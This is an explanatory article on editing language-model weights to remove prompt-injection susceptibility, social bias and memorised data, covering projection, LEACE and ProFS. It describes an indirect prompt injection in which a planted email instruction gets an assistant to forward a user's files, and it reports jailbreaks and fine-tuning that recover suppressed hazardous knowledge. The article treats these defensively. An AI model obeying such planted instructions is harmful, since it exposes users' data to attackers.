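# Editing the weights of language models to remove prompt injection, bias and sensitive data

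## How language models store and pass on information

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (often billions) that are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Training stores grammar and facts in the weights, along with unwanted material. A weight edit is a targeted change to some of these numbers after training, meant to stop one unwanted behaviour and leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim of model editing in a similar way, as changing behaviour in one area without affecting other inputs or incurring the cost of training a new model.

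Developers want to remove sensitive data, social bias and susceptibility to prompt injection, and these are rather different things to remove.

Language models can reveal sensitive data. Gizmodo (2026) reported that a software developer in Israel began to get customer-service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his phone number. Memorised training data is the suspected cause, but this has not been proved. Models do memorise text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports recovering more than 10,000 distinct training passages word for word from ChatGPT with $200 of queries. Text that a model can reproduce must be stored somewhere in its weights. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) quotes an estimate that GPT-Neo 6B, an open model that can emit nearly a gigabyte of its training text, uses about a tenth of its capacity for verbatim copies.

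A stereotype about a profession is a learned tendency that no single passage contains. Given the opening "I asked the nurse a question, and", a biased model tends to continue with "she". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites work that used sentences like this to study a gender-bias feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

Prompt injection makes a language model follow instructions from the wrong source. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, one message contains an instruction to forward the user's files to an outside address, and the assistant forwards them. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a real sample of the same form and attributes the fault to the model treating text that arrived as data as if it were an instruction. The attack is called "indirect" because the attacker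 plants text where the model will read it, without changing the user's prompt. A developer may want to remove a phone number from a model entirely, but an assistant still needs to follow instructions, so an edit against prompt injection has to stop it from following planted instructions while preserving its ability to follow legitimate ones.

### A token's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of similar layers (96 in GPT-3). Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a competent model completes with "Apple", the model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table called the embedding. The layers then update each token's vector, which is called the residual stream and has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer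 Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds a result back, while the stream itself does no processing.

That work happens in two steps. Attention comes first and moves information between tokens: each of several attention heads reads from the stream at one token and writes to the stream at another, drawing only on the current token and earlier ones. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", a small network of two or three matrices) then processes each token separately. If h is a token's vector on the way in, a what attention adds and m what the MLP layer adds, the vector on the way out is

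h′ = h + a + m

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

Each layer adds to this sum without overwriting what is already there. As Elhage and colleagues point out, information that one layer adds persists until a later layer actively deletes it. An edit to an early layer therefore reaches every layer above it.

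*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how facts like the one about Beats Music are recalled in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models with 1.5 and 6 billion weights. At the last token of the subject's name ("Music"), the early MLP layers add attributes of the subject to the stream, many more than the question needs. The researchers translated the vector for "Iron Man" from an upper layer of GPT-2 back into tokens, and the top-scoring ones included Marvel, Avenger and Stark. The relation ("is owned by") then reaches the last token of the prompt, and attention heads in the upper layers move the matching attribute there from the subject.

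The researchers worked out this order by cutting connections. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Stopping it from attending to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked at earlier layers. They saw attention heads extract the answer in about 70% of the predictions, so the remaining answers came by some other route.

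### Weights, activations and where to intervene

The numbers in the stream are called activations, and the model computes them while processing a particular text. It does this using matrices called weights. A developer can change either the activations or the weights, with different effects.

If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, replacing W with W + ΔW changes the output by ΔW·x for every input in every later prompt. *WAQS* (2026) therefore describes existing training-free weight edits as static and input-independent. The size of the change can still vary greatly, because some inputs align with ΔW much more than others, and careful editing methods exploit this variation.

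Activation steering leaves W unchanged and adds or subtracts a vector in the activations while the model runs, so the operator can choose which tokens it applies to. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four placements from earlier research: every prompt token, the last prompt token, the generated tokens, and all tokens. The maximum usable strength also depends on placement. On a Gemma model, it was ten times higher for the last prompt token alone than for the whole prompt.

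Intervening only at selected tokens is valuable against prompt injection. Russinovich subtracts a vector only at tokens returned by a tool, such as the body of an email, so the model processes a prompt without such tokens exactly as before. A weight edit has no label identifying those tokens. The same matrices process the user's request and the attacker's email, so the edit can treat them differently only if their activations already differ.

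Developers still have reasons to edit weights instead of retraining a model or filtering its text. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists three problems with retraining: it needs large datasets that are hard to collect, it takes a lot of computing hardware, and it is slow when a new attack needs a fix within days. Methods that need no training are cheaper and quicker to try, and quicker to roll back. Filtering requires running a second model to screen inputs or outputs, and any bad text that model misses gets through.

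Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Steer2Edit* that steering interrupts the fixed computation that fast serving software assumes, whereas an edited model runs as an ordinary standalone model with no extra computation per query. The difference between steering and editing matters most when a developer releases weights for anyone to download. Filters and steering code are separate software that the person running the model can leave out, but an edit is already part of the downloaded weights.

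Si and colleagues compared interventions on the input, internals and output of four models, which differed in family or size and had 7 to 70 billion weights. The internal interventions did better on truthfulness and bias but often made the model less useful. Only one of the 27 papers in their survey edited weights, so they offer little evidence on weight edits in particular.

### Features as directions

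Someone editing a model first has to find the behaviour in its activations. Most methods assume that a model represents a feature (a property of the input, such as being written in French) as a direction in activation space. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to the model adjusting a large set of sliders, one for each direction.

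The idea goes back to word vectors, where researchers noticed that

king − queen ≈ man − woman

so that a single "gender" vector leads from the male word to the female one in both pairs. As a claim about every feature it is false. Lee and colleagues collect the counterexamples, among them the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. It also matters a lot which feature one looks for. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations) told black stones from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Asked for "my stone" against "your stone", the same kind of probe reached 99%. The board was in the activations all along, in terms the researchers had not thought to use at first.

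The commonest way to find a direction takes nothing more than averages. Collect one set of prompts where the feature is present and another where it is absent, run the model on both, record the activations at some layer, and subtract:

v = (mean activation over the first set) − (mean activation over the second set)

Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) over prompts where the model obeyed an injected instruction and (1, 2) over matched prompts where it ignored one. Then v is (4, 0), and the direction is (1, 0). Subtracting removes whatever the two sets have in common, here the second number, but keeps accidental differences, so the prompts must be matched carefully. If all the obeyed instructions happened to be about money, v would partly be a direction for money. Russinovich guards against this by building episodes that differ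 only in the factor of interest and subtracting group averages. Sun and colleagues let the model write first, sort its completions by whether they show the behaviour, and then average.

A direction that separates two sets of prompts may not control the model's behaviour, because it can correlate with a behaviour that the model produces by other means. Only an intervention can show whether it has control. Two of the directions that Russinovich tested distinguished attacks cleanly, but adding or subtracting them did not control whether the model obeyed.

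### More features than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but language models appear to represent many more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes how networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which it calls superposition. The evidence came from small artificial networks, and the paper notes that it is unclear what carries over to real ones. Superposition has since become a standard assumption in the field.

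*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three features share a two-dimensional plane. Each feature is an arrow of length one, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart, so the overlap (inner product) of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, measuring the vector along each arrow gives 1, −½ and −½. A network that sets negative numbers to zero, as many do, recovers 1, 0, 0 exactly. If all three features are equally active, the arrows cancel and the vector is zero, the same as if none were active. Storing features this way therefore works as long as few are active at once. This is usually the case in text, because most sentences lack any particular feature, such as being about dogs or being in French.

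The same example shows why editing is difficult. Deleting everything along the first arrow also removes part of the other two, shortening each by about 13%. Real models have many more dimensions, so their directions can overlap much less. Shi and colleagues quote a bound under which, among 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by at least about 0.015. However, nothing guarantees that the overlaps in a trained model stay close to this minimum.

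### The MLP layer as a store of keys and values

Directions are a good way to describe tendencies such as bias, but for a single stored item like a phone number, researchers more often picture the MLP layer as a lookup table. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each neuron in the layer is one memory, with a key that detects a pattern in the text and a value that the layer adds to the stream when the key matches. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students look at the 25 passages that triggered each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, from passages ending in the word "substitutes" in the first layer to passages about television shows in the last.

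The neurons usually act together, though. A typical input activated hundreds of them per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. Deleting the neuron associated with a fact therefore may not delete the fact.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, extended the key-value idea from single neurons to the whole output matrix W, the last matrix in the MLP layer. Here the key k is the entire vector that enters W, and it identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle. The value v is the vector that W returns for that key, and it contains what the model associates with the subject, such as Seattle. Methods for rewriting stored associations build on this version. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.

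A single matrix can hold many such pairs because one can build it as a sum, with one term per pair:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Multiplying by the first key gives

Wk₁ = v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁) + v₃(k₃·k₁) + …

If the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, every term after the first vanishes and the matrix returns v₁ exactly. If k₂ overlaps k₁ by 0.1, the output also includes a tenth of v₂. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu et al., 2026) calls this cross-talk and proves that a full MLP layer behaves as a memory of the same general kind once one corrects for correlations among its inputs. Recall still works as long as the right value outscores the others by a wide enough margin. An edit that changes the answer for one key also shifts the answer for every key that overlaps it, which reduces that margin.

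How much of a fact is stored in these matrices is less settled. Meng and colleagues place the decisive step in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues traced "Beats Music" and similar prompts and found that lower MLP layers played a larger role. They also found that the attention heads that retrieve the answer often encode the link between subject and attribute in their own weights. An edit to a single MLP matrix may leave the link in those attention heads intact.

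## What it means to remove a representation

Suppose that after an edit a model no longer completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The link may be gone from the weights, or it may survive and come out in answer to a different question. Researchers who say they have removed something from a model can mean at least four things:

- The output standard: the unwanted output no longer appears.
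- The probe standard: no linear probe can read the property from the model's activations.
- The use standard: the representation no longer affects the model's behaviour.
- The recovery standard: nobody can get the information back from the weights, even with further training.

An edit can meet one of these and fail another.

### Wrong answers from activations that hold the right one

Most tests of removal use the output standard because it requires only a list of questions. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object in *Position* that a model can pass such a test by refusing to discuss the topic. A model trained from scratch without the data would sometimes guess part of the answer.

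A model can also answer wrongly while its activations contain the right answer. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model that had learned a set of news articles. They applied several unlearning methods, which are meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain data. They then trained a decoder at each layer to answer questions from that layer's activations, using 80% of the questions for training and the rest for testing. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party, the model answered 2004 after unlearning with NPO, a method that trains the model to make the original answers less likely. The decoder at layer 28, three layers before the last, gave the correct year, 2005.

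Their explanation starts from the unembedding matrix E, which computes the token scores from the last activation vector r. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. Suppose that, for some direction v, all the entries of Ev are equal. Moving r along v then adds the same number to every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Information stored along v therefore remains in the activations without affecting the output. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that the output can leak at most ε² times the variance of the signal along v, where ε measures how far the entries of Ev are from being equal. The information in the activations does not depend on E, so training can bring the leak to zero without changing the activations. But the proof covers only the last step of the computation. The date turned up three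 layers earlier, so the layers in between may have hidden it another way.

Whether an edit meets the probe standard depends on the probe. RMU, a widely used unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous topics, holds up well against linear probes that choose between multiple-choice answers. The decoder that Reisizadeh and colleagues trained, which writes its answer token by token, recovered more. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, likewise found no trace of the erased knowledge with linear probes, either in RMU models or models edited with their own method, ELM. But when processing text on the erased topic, both kinds of model had abnormally sized activations in the early layers, and the RMU models had them in every layer. A model that had never learned about the topic would presumably have activations of normal size.

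### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a test in *Amnesic Probing* for whether a model uses a property that a probe can read from its activations. They train a linear classifier to predict the property, remove the directions it relies on, and repeat until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the model on the altered activations. If its predictions do not get worse, the model was not using the property at that point in its computation, at least not in a form that a linear classifier can find.

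They tried this on the last layer of BERT, an early transformer that predicts words anywhere in a sentence. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing. Deleting that information meant removing 36 directions and left word-prediction accuracy at 94%, very slightly higher than before. A probe for detailed part-of-speech labels was about as accurate, at 90%, but deleting those labels cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. That deletion removed 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which would damage any model, so they separately tested removing 585 random directions, which lowered accuracy only to 56%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much the model relied on a property.

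At its last layer, then, unedited BERT already meets the use standard for phrase beginnings but fails the probe standard. This makes it hard to rank the standards from weak to strong. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) proposes such a ranking, from suppressed behaviour to weakened internal representations to true forgetting, but it has no obvious place for information that is present and unused.

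Later layers can also rebuild what an edit deletes, and a developer who checks only the edited layer would miss this. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes at later layers could still predict the labels, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower.

### Toxic components that stay in place

The use standard is hardest to apply to a component that still works but that nothing triggers. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found such a case in GPT-2 medium. They trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then picked out the 128 MLP neurons whose value vectors (the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream) were closest in direction to the probe. The top vectors translated into tokens that were mostly swear words and insults. On prompts chosen to provoke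 toxic text, subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

They then trained the model with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which makes the preferred one in each pair of continuations more likely. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic vectors were still there. Every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. The training had changed how strongly the toxic neurons fired.

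A neuron with key k and value v adds σ(x·k)v to the residual stream, where x is the incoming activation vector and σ is a function that turns negative numbers into values near zero. DPO slightly changed many value vectors in earlier layers, which together shifted x by an offset δ. For illustration, if x·k used to be 2 and δ·k is −3, the neuron now receives −1 and adds almost nothing. Its toxic vector v is still intact, which Lee and colleagues confirmed by restoring the toxicity to its original level.

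DPO removed nothing here by the recovery standard. Whether it removed anything by the use standard depends on the inputs. The toxic vectors had much less effect on the 1,199 test prompts, but they would have their old effect on any prompt whose activations the offset doesn't move far enough. Anyone who claims that a representation no longer affects behaviour therefore has to specify which inputs the claim covers.

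Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) revised this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which Lee co-authored. They took four models before DPO and set only the most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, about half of which moved towards toxicity and half away from it. The value vectors again hardly changed, so DPO still did not remove the toxic components. But toxicity depended on far more of the network than the few neurons that look toxic, so deleting only those neurons is unlikely to remove it.

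### Gone from the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the recovery standard a precise form. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Had the true answer been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the answer only if that difference disappears, so that the edited weights would look the same, apart from the randomness of training, whichever year was right. In symbols,

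I(θ′; Y) = 0

where θ′ is the edited weights, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model. Researchers can only attack the model and examine its output, and a failed attack doesn't show that a better one would also fail. *SoK* (2025), an overview of unlearning methods, therefore describes full and irreversible erasure as hard to guarantee and suppression as the more pragmatic aim.

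Methods that fail a strict definition of removal can pass a looser one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed. It classifies knowledge removed by RMU and NPO as erased, while acknowledging that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. Reisizadeh and colleagues call the effect of these methods an illusion of forgetting. The disagreement is only partly about words, because Deeb and Roger cite work in which jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) drew hazardous information out of RMU models, which would make RMU fail even the looser test.

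Weight edits can also suppress a behaviour without removing the model's knowledge of it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set to zero the weights that contributed most to harmful answers and little to ordinary ones. These were about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. The edited models produced far less harmful material, even under jailbreaks, but could still recognise a harmful request and explain the danger. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which would count as a failure if the edit was meant to withstand further training.

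### Three kinds of target

A phone number is a stored item that came from particular documents, so one can ask what the model would be like without them. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for producing a model nearly indistinguishable from one trained on the same data without the part to be forgotten. The recovery standard suits a leaked number, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and the model has no legitimate use for the digits. Larger items have less clear boundaries. A request to forget Stephen King, an example from Yoon and colleagues, could cover his life, his novels or the films based on them.

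Social bias shares its representation with legitimate knowledge. The information about gender that makes a model continue a sentence about a nurse with "she" probably also helps it work out that "she" refers to Maria and not to John. A developer cannot define the removal of bias by naming data to leave out, as they could for a phone number. Applying the probe standard to gender would make the model worse at understanding ordinary text. The developer wants gender to stop affecting the model's guesses about professions but still help it interpret pronouns. This applies the use standard only in certain contexts, which somebody has to choose.

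In a prompt injection, obeying the instruction is wrong only because of where it came from, so the use standard again fits, restricted to instructions from untrusted sources. The output standard does not fit, because the assistant must still forward files when its user asks. Meeting the probe standard would do harm, because a model that cannot tell an instruction from other text, or a user's request from the text of an email, has no basis for treating them differently.

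*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which models adopt an answer because the prompt hints at it. Training made the models follow hints less without teaching them which hints to follow. Earlier evaluations of these training methods used only hints that pointed to a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every hint would have looked like a success. An edit against prompt injection could fail in the same way, by making an assistant worse at following instructions in general.

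### The argument for editing weights

In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) give a clear example of the reasoning behind weight edits. They assume that an activation vector is roughly the sum of a part for common words, a toxic part and a part for context. They find the toxic part by comparing matched toxic and non-toxic sentences, then remove it from the weights in a single edit. The general form of this argument has five premises, each open to objection.

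1. The behaviour depends on an identifiable representation. It may instead come from small contributions all over the network, as Yang and colleagues found for toxicity.

2. A developer can find that representation, including every copy that matters. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) objects that existing methods mainly edit MLP layers and overlook knowledge in the token embeddings, which could make it easier for the model to relearn what it lost.

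3. The representation is separable from what should stay. This varies with the target: Orgad and colleagues could separate harmful answers from ordinary abilities, but the same method failed to isolate factual knowledge. Edits against bias and prompt injection depend on this premise most heavily, because in both cases the model needs much of the same information for legitimate work.

4. Changing the representation in the weights stops the behaviour on all inputs. Some inputs may reach it by another route, and an edit can also come too late in the computation. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the last layers mostly handle wording in a particular language, so editing them cannot erase knowledge that earlier layers already encode.

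5. The behaviour does not return. Further training can bring it back, even training on unrelated material, which is why *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) measures durability separately from the immediate effect. A developer who releases a model's weights has no control over what training other people give it.

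## Projecting a direction out of the weights

Once a developer has found a direction for an unwanted behaviour, the most direct weight edit stops the model from writing anything along that direction. The algebra is the same whether the direction represents toxicity, gender or obedience to planted instructions.

### From a direction to an edited matrix

Let v be the direction, scaled to length one. A matrix W that writes to the residual stream turns its input x into an output y = Wx. The inner product v·y measures how much of y lies along v, so subtracting (v·y)v leaves a vector with nothing along v:

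y − (v·y)v = (I − vvᵀ)y

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and vvᵀ is the square matrix with vᵢvⱼ in row i and column j. If P is the whole bracket, then Py = PWx, so the developer can multiply P by W once, save the result in place of W, and run the model as before. If the behaviour occupies several directions, the developer makes them perpendicular to one another, stores them as the columns of a matrix V, and uses P = I − VVᵀ.

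Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Then

P = [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]]

PW = [[0.8, −0.8], [−0.6, 0.6]]

Before the edit, the input (1, 0) gave (2, 1), which has a component of 2 along v. It now gives (0.8, −0.6), which has a component of 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 along v. Every other input also gives a multiple of (0.8, −0.6), because removing one of two dimensions leaves only a line.

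Side effects come from features that overlap v. Suppose the model represents a wanted feature as (1, 0), which overlaps v by 0.6. P turns it into (0.64, −0.48), a vector of length 0.8. A later layer that measures the feature along its old direction gets 0.64 instead of 1, and a layer that reads the second coordinate gets −0.48 instead of 0. A feature that overlaps v by c keeps a fraction √(1 − c²) of its length. An overlap of 0.1 shortens it by about 0.5%, so one projection does little to unrelated features but can damage those closely tied to the target.

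Editing one matrix usually leaves a component along v in the stream, because the embedding table, the attention output matrices and the MLP output matrices can all write along v. If the developer projects v out of all of them, and out of any constant (bias) vectors that the layers add, the stream has no component along v at any layer. Even then, the model may encode the same information along other directions.

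### How much a linear eraser has to delete

*Amnesic Probing* deletes directions repeatedly because several directions each carry part of the information, so a single round usually fails. It uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a procedure from *Null It Out* (2020). Each round trains a new linear classifier and projects the activations onto its nullspace (the set of vectors that it scores as zero). The final eraser is the product of all the projections.

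This deletes much more than it has to. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average activation, so classes with the same average activation get the same average score. Classifiers usually train on a convex loss. Spreading the scores around their average can't lower the expected value of such a loss, so the classifier can do no better than to give every input the same score.

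With two classes, an eraser only has to remove one direction, the difference between the two class averages. This explains an earlier result in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), where projecting out this difference once hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag.

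The extra deletions can mislead researchers about what information a model uses. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while the LEACE method had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Some of the harm that researchers had attributed to losing grammatical information probably came from losing hundreds of unrelated dimensions.

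### LEACE's closed form

Many erasers make the class averages equal. LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least. Let d be the difference between the two class averages, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. If Σ has an inverse, the formula for two classes reduces to

r(x) = x − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d

The bracket is a number, so each activation moves along d by an amount that depends on all its coordinates. LEACE rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, projects, and undoes the rescaling. If the data already has zero mean and varies equally in every direction, Σ is the identity and the formula becomes ordinary projection. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, under those same assumptions, steering activations to erase a concept is the same operation as LEACE.

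The coordinates of real activations are correlated, and LEACE uses this to change the activations less than ordinary projection does. Suppose two coordinates have mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the classes differ on average only in the first. Ordinary projection sets the first coordinate to zero, which is an average squared change of 1. LEACE sets it to 0.8 times the second coordinate, which is the best linear estimate of its old value, and the average squared change is only 0.36. Because the second coordinate has the same average in both classes, the new first coordinate does too. *LEACE* proves that no affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that equalises the averages has a smaller average squared change, whichever inner product is used to measure length.

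The difference matters a lot when someone erases a concept from every layer. In one experiment, researchers erased part-of-speech information from the input to each layer of a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model. They started at the bottom layer and refitted the edit at each step, because every edit changes what the next layer receives. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. SAL, an older method that ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting words by their overall frequency alone. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69.

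These experiments changed activations as the model ran. A developer could get the same effect by editing the weights, since an affine map followed by a matrix is another matrix plus a constant. But the constant has to be added as a bias term, and some models have none.

### What survives linear erasure

Suppose one class of activations lies at −1 and 1 along some axis and the other at −3 and 3. Both classes average zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove. Squaring the coordinate gives 1 for the first class and 9 for the second, which separates them perfectly, and an MLP layer can compute something close to a square. Without squaring, a cut-off placed by hand at 2 would still classify three-quarters of the points correctly. The theorem is about expected loss, so it doesn't rule out other uses of a linear score, such as this cut-off. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about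 ranking, that a linear score can still tend to place members of one group above members of the other after their averages match.

Information can also survive inside subgroups. For example, women's activations might average +1 among nurses and −1 among surgeons, while men's do the reverse. If both genders split evenly between the jobs, the overall averages match, but anyone who knows a person's job can infer their gender from the activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes guarding a concept across the whole dataset, as LEACE does, from guarding it within each category of the task. This distinction may explain the results of *LEACE*, which erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions dropped from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap in its hit rates between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084.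 After the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased representations, the gap rose again to 0.158.

Some researchers try to remove non-linear information directly. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to detect the property, then uses the network's gradient to move each activation to the network's decision boundary. The required move differs between activations, so a developer could not build it into the weights as a single projection matrix. *LEACE* conjectures that no edit can stop every non-linear classifier from detecting the property without doing much damage, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the property in encrypted form.

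### ProFS: projecting out toxicity

ProFS, the toxicity edit by Uppaal and colleagues, applies the projection to the weights. It starts from pairs of sentences, each with one sentence from Wikipedia and a toxic counterpart that a language model wrote. For each pair, the method records both sentences' activation vectors at a given layer and subtracts the non-toxic vector from the toxic one. The differences form the rows of a matrix T₀. The edit then takes three steps.

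The first is centring. Let μ be the average activation over the non-toxic sentences. ProFS removes the component of every difference along μ:

T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/|μ|²)

In GPT-2 medium, μ translated into commas, "the", "and" and other very common tokens, which the model needs in order to write at all.

The next step is singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the perpendicular directions that account for most of a matrix. The first k of these become the toxic directions v₁ to vₖ. In GPT-2 medium, the top two translated mostly into swear words and insults, while the third and fourth translated into words like "disclaimer" and "globalization", which reflect topics rather than toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues therefore used k = 2 for GPT-2 medium and k = 10 for the larger models.

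The last step is the projection from the worked example. From a middle layer upwards, the developer replaces each MLP output matrix W with (I − VVᵀ)W, where the columns of V are the k directions for that layer.

With 500 pairs, ProFS lowered the toxicity score of GPT-2 medium on provocative prompts from 48.0 to 26.8. DPO, the preference training shown earlier to leave toxic value vectors in place, lowered it to about 36.3 with 2,000 pairs. But ProFS reduced fluency more, raising perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5, compared with 29.9 for DPO. On Mistral 7B, ProFS lowered average accuracy over seven general tasks from 64.2% to 63.6%.

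Leaving out the centring step lowered the toxicity score to 9.9, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the continuations were gibberish, so toxicity alone is not enough to judge the edit. The model broke because the strongest direction in the uncentred matrix is essentially μ, so the edit deleted the common words first.

When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in up to half the pairs, ProFS's results stayed almost the same, whereas DPO's got worse. Swapping a pair's labels turns its difference t into −t. This doesn't change the singular directions of T, because they depend only on the sum of the matrices ttᵀ over all pairs, and (−t)(−t)ᵀ = ttᵀ. If ProFS used a plain average of the differences instead, they would cancel with half the pairs swapped. ProFS tolerates only swaps, though. If a pair differs in topic and not in toxicity, its difference still contributes to the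 sum, and with enough such pairs the method would delete a topic.

Uppaal and colleagues also connect ProFS to DPO mathematically. In a simplified model, the first step of DPO changes the weights using the same kind of activation differences as ProFS, averaged over the data. DPO needs many examples to average out the noise, while the decomposition in ProFS extracts the main directions at once. In GPT-2, the first DPO updates overlapped the ProFS directions far more than a random matrix would, especially in the upper layers.

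ProFS does not change the attention matrices or the lower layers, so both can still write along the toxic directions. Si and colleagues include ProFS in their survey but report no test of it against adversarial prompts.

### When a weight edit is steering

Projection is one case of a more general edit. Choose an output direction v, an input vector u and a strength β, and subtract βvuᵀ from the matrix. For any input x,

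(W − βvuᵀ)x = Wx − β(u·x)v

The edited matrix gives the old output minus a multiple of v, which is the same change activation steering makes at that place. The multiple, β(u·x), varies with the input, so u determines which inputs the edit affects strongly and which it doesn't affect at all. Projection is the case where β = 1 and u = Wᵀv. In the worked example, u = (2, 3), and subtracting vuᵀ from W gives the same PW as before.

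Ordinary steering subtracts a fixed amount of v at every chosen token. A weight edit can reproduce this fixed subtraction with a bias term, or with an input coordinate that is nearly constant across tokens. It can reproduce steering at selected tokens only if u·x is close to zero at all other tokens.

Sun and colleagues use this correspondence to turn steering vectors into weight edits. They argue that steering uniformly does unnecessary harm, because a small and uneven set of components produces most behaviours. Steer2Edit therefore gives each attention head or MLP neuron a separate vuᵀ edit with its own strength.

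### GPT-6 Astra and the thinking loops

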